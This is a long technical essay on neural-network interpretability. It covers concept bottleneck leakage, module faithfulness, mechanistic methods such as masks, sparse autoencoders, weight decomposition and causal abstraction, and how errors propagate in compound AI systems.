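- They restricted the count module. Simply adding the probabilities gives it no way to do other modules' work, but 20 boxes with a 5% probability each would then count as one object. A version with fewer than 300 adjustable numbers learned to ignore faint and overlapping boxes.
- They removed the context by hiding the rest of the sentence from each module.
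- They pre-trained *find* and *filter* on simple questions, such as "Are there any red cars?", with the right boxes marked.

Together these raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47, still only about half of the maximum, and lowered accuracy by a modest 2.5 percentage points. On average, fewer than half of the boxes that the best version selected were correct.

The score also doesn't distinguish between a module that does the wrong job and one that does the right job badly. *Find[dogs]* scored 0.71 on average, but the score for safety pins, which are rare in the data, was 0.05. A module that can't recognise a safety pin isn't necessarily doing another module's work. Both failures make the intermediate results unreliable, but only doing the wrong job makes the program a misleading description of how the system works.

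Making modules more faithful didn't always reduce accuracy. In a second set of experiments, module networks answered questions about written passages. Supervising some of the intermediate results made the modules considerably more faithful and left performance about the same (65.3 before and 65.7 after, on a scale of 100). Faithfulness also depended on which modules the network had. When the researchers removed the modules for sorting and comparing, *find* handled a question about the longest touchdown by picking out that one touchdown instead of listing them all, so its label no longer described what it did.

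The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules work better on new combinations. With photographs, Subramanian and colleagues tested programs that were longer than those in training, contained more filters or combined two kinds of module for the first time. The faithful networks had no advantage, and the least faithful one tended to do best. With text, they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. But the supervision also gave the modules extra information, so their faithfulness may not explain the improvement.

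Some later systems avoid the problem by not training the steps together on the final answer, so training can't move work from one step to another. In VisProg and ViperGPT, both presented in 2023, a language model writes a program whose steps call existing vision models. The steps can still fail. For example, a ready-made detector may depend on familiar colours, as TbD-net's cube module did.

### Concept bottleneck models

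Much of the recent research on named parts inside a trained network concerns a simpler design, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first, *g*, estimates how likely it is that each concept on a list applies to an input *x*. The second, *f*, predicts the answer from those estimates:

ŷ = f( g(x) )

Given a photograph of a bird, the first stage might return 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.2 for "hooked beak", and the second stage predicts the species from these scores. A person can change a score and have the second stage recompute the answer. For example, a radiologist who notices bone spurs on an X-ray can set the score for bone spurs directly, which would be very hard to do by editing pixels.

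Designers can train the two stages independently or jointly. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept labels. In joint training, both stages learn together, so the second can use anything the scores contain, which makes leakage possible.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two forms of leakage in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B). This is the average amount, in bits, by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept *i*, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the correct answer. Inter-concept leakage means that the representation contains more information about another concept *j* than the true label does:

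I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Task leakage means that it contains more information about the answer than the true label does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Suppose four kinds of bird are equally common, and a model gives them these scores for black wings:

| Wings | Beak | Score for "black wings" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Hooked | 0.9 |
| Black | Straight | 0.8 |
| Pale | Hooked | 0.2 |
| Pale | Straight | 0.1 |

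The true colour of a bird's wings provides no information about its beak, so I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) is 0 bits. The model's wing score identifies the beak exactly, so I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) is 1 bit. If hooked beaks belong to species A and straight beaks to species B, the score also leaks 1 bit about the species. Checking the model's accuracy on wings would not reveal the leak, because every score is on the correct side of 0.5. The bank's extractor leaked information in the same way when its income figures also reflected the type of contract.

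Because of this leakage, an accurate intervention can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose a bird with black wings and a straight beak has a score of 0.8 for black wings, and the model correctly identifies it as species B. A birdwatcher confirms that the wings are black and raises the score to 0.9, a typical value for black wings. The second stage then incorrectly returns species A.

### The case against leakage

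*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the ordinary design includes nothing to prevent leakage. Training requires each component to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, the component for black wings could encode the whole photograph and still meet the requirement.

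One method penalizes any variation in a component that its concept doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the component towards 3 when the concept applies and towards −3 when it doesn't. The component for black wings should then have nearly the same value for every bird that has them, which leaves no room for information about beaks.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues chose facts about the images that weren't on the concept list, such as the colour of a wall. They trained one classifier to predict such a fact from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's representation. The measure is how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the fact, as a percentage. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with their strictest version, using facts that are relevant to the task:

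| Images | Leakage, ordinary (%) | Leakage, strict (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, simple objects | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D, simple scenes | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB, birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2, animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The ordinary models even kept information irrelevant to the answer. In Shapes3D, where the task was to name a shape, knowing the representation reduced uncertainty about the scene's orientation by 20.6%.

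On the first two datasets, accuracy collapsed once the leak was closed, so nearly all the useful information must have come from outside the concept list. A person reading the ordinary model's concepts could not have told why it was almost always right. Almudévar and colleagues therefore don't regard the loss of accuracy as a defect, though an owner who needs correct answers may disagree.

The remedy worked much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strictest version reduced accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and removed hardly any of the measured leakage. The leakage measurement also depends on what the classifiers can detect and which facts the researchers chose to look for.

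Their correction experiments support the criticism. On datasets where the concepts were informative, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary models. Versions with a low or medium penalty generally improved most when people corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where little information leaked, the methods performed almost identically.

### The case for some leakage

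Espinosa Zarlenga replies that real concept lists are almost always incomplete. A list without "scales" makes it hard to recognise a reptile, and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. A model restricted to the listed concepts will make avoidable mistakes. He prefers to let the missing information through in a controlled form, which he calls benign leakage.

The definition divides each representation into C̄ᵢ, the component that a person changes when correcting concept *i*, and Rᵢ, everything else. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires the residual parts, R, to preserve whatever the input X reveals about the answer beyond the listed concepts:

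I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The second, localisation, requires the information that a concept adds about the answer to be in the component that people change:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means all concepts except *i*. The leaky bird model fails this second condition if its wing score has only one component, because changing the score to correct the wings also changes the information about the beak.

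To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that measures the error after someone has corrected every concept:

L_int = average error of f( g(x | C := c) )

The notation C := c means that every concept is set to its true value. The second stage can keep this error low by using both the corrected concepts and the residual information. He argues that networks will also tend to localise each concept, because using the corrected component is simpler than storing the same information elsewhere.

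His main example is a hybrid model that identifies 200 species of bird. It has 22 labelled concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabelled units, which connects the input to the second stage and bypasses the concepts. With a strong weight on the added loss, L_int, the hybrid reached 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid improved more when people corrected its concepts. Corrections had little effect on similar leaky models trained without L_int.

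For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. The hybrid and the strict model shared 4.31 of the five on average, almost as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.45). He asks why people should call the strict model interpretable but not the hybrid.

The five largest weights leave out the combined effect of everything else. Much of the hybrid's 25.7-point advantage must come from information that no label describes, and the hybrid's accuracy on the concepts doesn't show what that information is. A truly strict model's predictions, even wrong ones, follow entirely from its concepts, although Espinosa Zarlenga is right that incomplete concepts can't fully explain the correct answer for any model.

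The two sides partly want different things from a label. Almudévar and colleagues want a component labelled "black wings" to carry that concept and nothing else. Espinosa Zarlenga requires only that the component indicate the concept accurately and respond properly when someone corrects it. His experiments are good evidence that leakage needn't prevent correction, but they don't establish that a person can read the reasons for a prediction from the concept scores.

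### Corrections that make the answer worse

A later paper weakens the claim about correction as well. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, point out that people will rarely correct every concept on a long list. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts, S, as the change in average error:

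η(S) = error after correcting S − error with no corrections

A positive value means that the corrections made the model worse.

Suppose a model identifies a crow if its scores for "black wings" and "large" add up to at least 0.9. A particular crow has black wings but isn't large by the dataset's standard, so the correct scores are 1 and 0. The model gives 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1, so it correctly answers "crow". If a user corrects "large" to 0, the total falls to 0.4 and the model no longer answers "crow". Correcting "black wings" to 1 as well brings the total back to 1 and restores the right answer. A user who stopped after the first correction would therefore get a wrong answer, while one who changed nothing would get the right one.

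Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can do harm even when the localisation condition holds exactly and the sufficiency condition holds as closely as one likes. The harm in their proof can be arbitrarily large, but only because they measure it by squared error, which has no upper limit. It arises because a correction changes the concept but not the side channel. The second stage may have learned to interpret the two together, including the first stage's usual mistakes, so a correction can produce a combination it wasn't trained on.

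They then tested hybrid models on the bird photographs with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error was higher at some point than with no corrections.

Their remedy is a second loss for training, which penalises any single correction that raises the error:

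L_mono = average of max( 0, error after one more correction − error before it )

If the error goes from 0.50 to 0.54 and then to 0.46, L_int depends only on the final 0.46, while L_mono also penalises the rise of 0.04. Adding L_mono reduced the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%. Accuracy without corrections was 78.21% with L_int alone and 78.11% with both.

The harm behind the 91.2% figure was small on average. An order counts as harmful however small the increase, and the largest increase along each order averaged only 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both losses. Because these are averages over many photographs, a correction could still badly affect the answer for one bird. Harm was also more common when the concept list left out more of the relevant information, which is the situation benign leakage is supposed to handle.

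### The cost of closing a side channel

Debot and Marra (2025) note in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that a model can respond well to corrections while its side channel carries much of the information it needs. Successful corrections therefore don't show that a model relies mainly on its concepts. To measure this reliance directly, they propose the Sidechannel Independence Score, which is the share of the model's answers that stay the same when they replace the information in the side channel with something that doesn't depend on the input.

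If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 60%. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this case, but the formula they cite gives roughly 56% to 64%.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts contained everything they needed. Debot and Marra therefore add a penalty during training when the two sets of answers differ. They tested this on photographs of celebrities, using concepts such as grey hair to predict whether a person was young. The most accurate linear model reached 84.94% accuracy without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of its largest weights belonged to unnamed units in the side channel when it was trained without the penalty, but to named concepts when the penalty was added.

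A loss of 0.19 points in accuracy is negligible, but these were the most accurate models of each kind, and a stronger penalty can reduce accuracy further. The loss also depends on how simple the second stage is. In another task, models had to add the digits shown in two pictures. The concepts were the digits, so the list of concepts was complete. Even so, the accurate linear models depended wholly on the side channel, and those that didn't depend on it were very inaccurate.

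A model can need a side channel even when no information is missing from its concepts. For example, suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts applies. A weighted sum of the two can't express this, for the same reason that it can't pick out only black circles and white triangles. A side channel can provide two extra units, one for "the first but not the second" and one for "the second but not the first". The linear stage then only has to add them.

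A neural network in the second stage could learn the rule from the concepts alone. When Debot and Marra applied the penalty on the digit task, such models were accurate and independent of the side channel. But the network's rule is hard to read, so people know which concepts the answer depends on but not how they determine it. If designers can foresee the useful combinations of concepts, they can name each one and keep the linear rule.

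### What a label guarantees

A label by itself guarantees very little. In a module network trained only on final answers, it describes the designer's intention. In a concept bottleneck model, training at least rewards the part for predicting its concept, but that doesn't settle how the part behaves with unusual inputs, what else it carries or what happens after a correction. Each of these needs its own test:

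| What someone wants to rely on | Test | Training that can help |
|---|---|---|
| The part's output matches its label | Compare it with human labels, including for unusual combinations | Supervise the part directly on varied examples |
| The part carries nothing else | Try to predict other facts from its output | Penalise variation that the label doesn't explain |
| Answers depend only on labelled parts | Replace the side channel and count the changed answers | Penalise answers that change |
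| Corrections help | Correct different subsets in different orders | Penalise corrections that increase the error |

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. The leaky bird model's wing scores are perfectly accurate but also contain information about the beak. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid responds well to corrections but uses 500 unlabelled units.

People who use the same system may also need different guarantees. A loan applicant whose payslip the bank has misread needs to know that correcting her income will lead to a proper decision. A regulator who wants her address excluded from the decision needs to know that the income figure doesn't also encode the address. The bank can test this by checking whether the extractor's figures help predict the postcodes of people with the same true income. It can run the same test for age or contract type if it has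 those records, but not for a fact that nobody recorded.

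## Can readable parts be found in a network that was not built from them?

Most neural networks, including today's large language models, have no parts named "find dogs" or "black wings". If such a network divides its work among parts, it learned to do so during training, and people have to discover the division afterwards. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find these parts in trained networks. They need a way to propose parts and a way to check that the network uses them.

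### Isolating a function with a mask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among a network's weights, the strengths of its connections. They argued that neurons are often just shared wires, while the weights do the computing. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on a whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose one function, such as addition, and give every weight a switch that either keeps it or sets it to zero.
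3. Train the switches on examples of that function alone, with a penalty for keeping weights. Weights that the function doesn't need tend to go.
4. Reverse all the switches, which removes the proposed module and keeps everything else, and see which abilities survive.

The mask switches each weight fully on or off because scaling the weights might create a new function instead of revealing one the network already has.

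Networks that learned both to add and to multiply used partly different weights for the two operations, especially in their middle layers. In another experiment, networks received four numbers and had to return *a + b* and *c + d*, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs. The networks learned addition twice, whereas a programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice. When the researchers removed one recurrent network's weights for *a + b*, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 2%, while its accuracy on *c + d* stayed at 100%. Across all the networks they tried, accuracy on the other sum stayed between 92% and 100%.

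Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle to sharing one adder. A network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the adder in the same format and then send the results to different places. This is hard to learn in an ordinary network because the weights that move information also transform it.

They found something similar on SCAN, which tests commands such as "jump twice". They first trained networks on every kind of command, then trained masks on a set that included "jump" only by itself. The masks removed weights that the networks needed for "jump" in combinations, including nearly half of one network's output weights for JUMP. Different combinations therefore depended on different weights. These networks were small, but larger ones do reuse some components, such as the attention heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B.

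### Functions that share every neuron

A mask can isolate a module only if the module occupies its own set of weights. The earlier network that mixed colour and shape across two neurons has no such module, but an analyst can convert the neurons' activities to colour and shape, set colour to zero, and convert the result back. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* applies this procedure to larger networks, using a learned matrix for the conversion.

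The paper scores a division by disabling each part in turn:

DDI = max( 0, smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss )

DDI stands for double dissociation index. Suppose disabling part A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 5 on task B, while disabling part B lowers it by 50 on task B and 10 on task A. The index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

The researchers trained recurrent networks on 11 simple tasks and tried to separate two of them: pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with tanh, a smooth activation function, dividing up the neurons gave a score of 0.00. Allowing a rotation of the activity raised the score to 0.37, and allowing any invertible linear transformation, with a limit on how much it could stretch the space, raised it to 0.47.

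To check whether its transformations were simply flexible enough to separate anything, the paper tested them on ten networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a display. The learned transformations scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random transformations with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for transformations learned from shuffled answers. The method failed on tasks that share most of their computation, such as choosing the stronger stimulus with and without a delay.

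The separation depends on what the network has learned, but the analyst chooses which two functions to separate and gives the method examples of each. Another analyst could choose other functions and divide the same network differently. It therefore makes more sense to call a network modular with respect to a given pair of functions than to look for a single correct list of its modules.

Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction of activity predicted the strength of the motion fairly well (R² = 0.77, where 1 is perfect), but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The paper also reports separate subspaces for content and style in vision models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. These were tested by checking which images or sentences had similar activity,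 without disabling anything, so it is less certain that the models use them.

### Features, circuits and weight components

Analysts often don't know which functions to look for, so they use methods that propose parts themselves. The best-known method, the sparse autoencoder, describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the activity, dᵢ is a fixed direction for feature *i*, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The method deals with superposition by allowing far more features than neurons, but training keeps most aᵢ at zero for any one input.

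Suppose two neurons carry three features: "French" in the direction (1, 0), "computer code" in the direction (0, 1) and "legal text" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) could mean French at strength 3 plus code at strength 4, or legal text at strength 5. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few features, so it tends to select the second reading. This is usually reasonable, but it would be wrong for a French comment in a computer program. The list of features also depends on the analyst's settings. If the analyst allows more features, a broad one such as "punctuation" may split into several narrow ones.

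A list of features doesn't explain how the network gets from one to the next. To explain this, researchers look for circuits, the connected parts that carry out a particular task. One approach replaces some of the network's layers with transcoders, simpler functions that imitate a layer through sparse features, and then draws an attribution graph of the features that influenced an answer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) credit such methods with advancing the understanding of what networks represent. But they object that the replacement functions have a different form from the original network, which makes it hard to work out which weights to edit to change a behaviour, or how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

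They divide the weights themselves. A weight matrix W turns a layer's inputs into outputs, and they write it as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each of these components with two vectors, v_c, which determines what the component reads from the input, and u_c, which determines what it writes to the output. For example, one component might read the sum of two inputs and write it to the first output, while another reads their difference and writes it to the second. If the inputs are 2 and 2, the outputs are 4 and 0, and an analyst could delete the difference component without changing the result. If the inputs are 2 and −2, the outputs are 0 and 4, and the analyst could delete the sum component instead.

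The components must add up to the original weights and be simple, and only a few of them can matter for any one input. Removing any combination of the others must not change the output. Every combination matters because components can cancel each other out. If two supposedly unnecessary components add 5 and −5 to an output, removing both changes nothing, but removing one shifts the output by 5, so the network was using them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes an earlier method that tried random removals, while Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most damaging ones.

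The researchers applied their method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In its attention layers, the components typically spanned several attention heads, so the units the network used did not match the ones its designers had built. One pair of components responded to "it" followed by a verb such as "is". As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, which directly tested whether they understood that part of the model. They call components that meet all their conditions strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but note in a footnote that this assumes networks beyond toy examples have true mechanisms.

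### Training for separable parts

Designers can make this search easier by training a network to be simple inside, without deciding in advance what each part should do. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did this for small networks that learn to move around a grid by trial and error. They gave every neuron a position and penalised long connections:

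cost = λ Σ log( (d − d_s) |w| + 1 )

In this formula, w is a connection's weight, d is the distance it covers, d_s adjusts how much distance matters compared with weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, neurons could also swap places to shorten their connections.

As the penalty grew, the networks split into two modules, one for up and down movements and one for left and right. The inputs for an object's vertical position ended up next to the outputs for moving up and down. To test the modules, Soligo and colleagues disabled them one at a time by setting all of a module's parameters to a large negative number. In one network, disabling one module cut up and down movements by 95%. In a less strongly penalised network, disabling one module cut up and down movements by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right movements by only 42%.

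At the point where modules appeared, the average return (here equal to the success rate) fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in two tasks with moving obstacles, but by only 0.8% in a task about reaching the right key. The networks also had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the grids had at most 18 cells.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used a similar idea for language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

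Researchers tested sparse and ordinary models on 20 small tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it when every other neuron was frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

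The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model needs to close the quotation.

A circuit for counting nested brackets gave a more demanding test. Gao and colleagues found that the model estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts an unexpected failure is much more convincing than one that fits only the examples that inspired it. However, the researchers chose the three circuits they studied in detail because they seemed simple, and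 each took about a day of work.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given total size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models offered a better balance between circuit size and prediction quality, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the same trade-off and suggests that increasing size and sparsity together may be a way forward.

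Later work looks at single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one by one, which isn't true of ordinary models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which makes the overall share of interpretable weights less informative. If 999 in 1,000 weights are zero, an analyst could explain 99.9% of them without learning what the model computes.

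Sparse training produces a new model, so it doesn't explain an existing one. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. They call the results preliminary.

### Swapping internal values

Disabling a part shows whether it matters. To find out what it represents, researchers copy its activity on one input into the network's run on another, as Yang and colleagues did with word patterns. In causal abstraction, the analyst writes a simple causal model of the computation, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether the same swap has the same effect in the model and the network.

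Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly. It might compute *a + b* and then add *c*, or compute *b + c* and then add *a*. No ordinary test can distinguish the two, because the answers are always the same. So the analyst runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, and on 4, 5 and 9, which gives 18. The analyst then repeats the first run, but copies in the activity of one group of neurons from the second:

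| What the copied activity represents | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| *a + b* | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *b + c* | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| The final total | 18 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |

An answer of 12 supports the first account. The analyst would repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction came true.

The test is weaker if the analyst may redescribe the neurons freely. Suppose the network stores *a*, *b* and *c* in three separate neurons and adds them all in its last step, so it never computes *a + b* by itself. The analyst could still describe the first two neurons by their sum and difference, which are 3 and −1 in the first run. If the analyst replaces the sum with 9, its value in the second run, and keeps the difference at −1, the two neurons become 4 and 5, and the network outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted. Another analyst could do the same with *b*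 and *c* and get 15. Both accounts would pass every test, although they give different orders for the steps and the network uses neither.

More flexible descriptions make this worse. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that any high-level explanation can fit any division of a network if the mapping needn't be linear. The analyst therefore has to restrict the options in advance, as with Andreas's measure of compositionality. It also helps to try the same mapping method on random or shuffled data, because success there would mean that the method can fit an explanation to anything.

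### Structure, behaviour and description length

Causal abstraction tests an explanation that somebody already has. Gauderis and colleagues ask how to choose among possible divisions of a network before anyone has explained them. Like Tull and colleagues, they treat a model as a diagram of boxes and wires. People can explain a box by its place in the diagram or by watching what it does, and the two explanations have to agree:

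I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

I_S maps the box directly to an explanation. The other route uses ⟦·⟧ to map the box to its actual computation, then I_C to map that computation to an explanation. A module labelled "find dogs" that returns only black dogs fails because the direct route gives "finds dogs" and the other gives "finds black dogs".

Agreement isn't enough, since "a mathematical function" is a correct description of every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require an explanation to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild each part from it, within an agreed margin of error. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest. They measure length in bits:

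L(model's behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour, given the explanation)

The first term on the right is the explanation's complexity. The second is the number of extra bits needed to correct for what the explanation misses.

Their example is a small classifier with 64 inputs that identifies two kinds of animal and two colours. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. A single block connecting every input to every output needs 256 weights. In a second version, half the inputs pass through a bottleneck of four numbers, which feeds both the part for animals and the part for colours. The part for colours also reads the other half of the inputs directly. A third version cuts the connection from the bottleneck to the part for colours:

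| Division | Boxes and wires | Weights | Complexity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single block | 3 | 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 |
| Shared bottleneck | 10 | 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 |
| Separate paths | 9 | 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 |

Separate paths give the shortest description and are also the easiest to follow, because the part of the network for colours no longer depends on the part that identifies animals.

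The example assumes that cutting the connection leaves the classifier's behaviour unchanged. If the network instead used the connection to recognise colours in a few odd pictures, and describing these exceptions took 120 bits, the separate paths would need 1,744 + 120 = 1,864 bits in total, 40 more than the shared bottleneck. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on what an explanation may miss and then minimise its complexity, rather than minimising the total. An analyst should therefore choose the separate paths if they can tolerate 150 bits of error, but keep the bottleneck if they can tolerate only 100.

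A short description may still be hard to read, because each part has to be explained and a part that shortens the description may not correspond to any human concept. If a new division shortens the description of the structure by 80 bits but its parts take 100 more bits to explain, it is a worse explanation. The change in the structure's description is fairly easy to calculate, but how much explanation the parts need depends on who is reading. The paper deals with this by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure people are likely to understand, such as sparse ones. Its guarantee that shorter descriptions are better explanations holds only if the code consistently gives shorter descriptions to models that people find easier to understand, and whether it does is much of what we want to find out.

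The paper offers definitions, proofs and the classifier example, but no experiment on a trained network. The framework is still useful for comparing existing methods because it shows the trade-off in each. Attention heads are real parts of a transformer, but an analyst who studies them one at a time will miss functions that span several heads. An attribution graph may cross the boundaries between heads, but if it only has to match the model's final output, some of its parts may correspond to nothing in the model.

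### Can the account of a huge model be short?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the whole project of mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time. According to the essay, if a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably be far smaller. Any summary has to leave things out, and it will tend to omit the rare cases where much of the danger lies.

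The AI Frontiers essay also cites two setbacks at DeepMind. In 2023, researchers there spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The essay recommends studying broad patterns of activity instead, much as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. Its writer has worked on that approach, and some of the results above are newer than the essay. But those results don't resolve the problem of size. At two bytes per parameter, the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart would take up about 134 megabytes, so a one-terabyte model is more than 7,000 times larger.

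In the terms of Gauderis and colleagues, a one-paragraph account of such a model has a very small first term and a very large second one. The objection is therefore strong against an explanation meant to be short, complete and faithful all at once. It is weaker against a long account that people read a piece at a time, as engineers read the plans of an aircraft. Reading this way works only if the pieces interact in limited ways, a condition Simon called near-decomposability, and nobody has shown that the largest models meet it.

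People also rarely need a complete account. Gauderis and colleagues let the analyst measure errors only on the inputs that matter for a given purpose, so an explanation may be faithful enough for one use and not for another. Soligo and colleagues, for example, found and fixed a fault in a sparse network they had trained to play the video game Pong, without needing to understand the rest of the network. It relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle, which was a convenient clue because the opponent always follows the ball, but it would have played badly against an opponent that behaved differently. After they removed this input and retrained the network, it did only slightly worse.

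Partial accounts are much less useful for showing that a fault is absent. Finding one fault in the Pong network doesn't rule out others, and a circuit that explains how a model closes quotation marks in ordinary code may not be the only one that affects them. To claim that a model never does something, an analyst has to account for its unexplained parts, including those active only in rare cases.

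## How do errors travel between parts?

An engineer who understands every part of a system still has to work out what happens when one part makes a mistake and passes it on. Later parts may amplify the mistake, reduce it or correct it. Engineers call this error propagation, and it is a particular concern in compound AI systems, which combine several models, tools or retrieval steps, and often several agents.

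### Multiplying the chances of success

The simplest model treats a task as a chain of n steps. Each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the others, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The chance of success is then

P(success) = pⁿ

If each step in a chain succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 almost never succeeds. The bank's loan system has only three parts, so at that rate it would still be right about 97% of the time.

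Errors are often correlated, though. Suppose 1% of payslips are so blurred that all three of the bank's programs fail on them, and the programs make no other mistakes. Each program is still right 99% of the time, but now so is the whole system, because the errors all fall on the same applications. Correlation therefore helps a simple chain, but it hurts a system that relies on one part to catch another's mistakes, since both will fail on the same payslip.

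The formula also assumes that every error makes the final result wrong. If the bank requires an income of 2,000, the decision doesn't change when the extractor returns 2,600 instead of 2,900. A later part may also repair a mistake. If the reader outputs the letter O in place of the zeros in "2,600", a good extractor will probably still return the right number.

All of this makes the formula too pessimistic. It can also be too optimistic, because people usually measure p by testing each part on clean inputs. A part that is right 99% of the time on clean text may do much worse on the garbled output of the part before it.

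### Voting on a million small steps

One way to keep errors from travelling between parts is to correct them at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

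The new system, MAKER, handles each move separately:

1. It gives a language model the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It counts the other responses as votes and stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
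4. It passes the winning position to the next step, so no call has to read the whole history.

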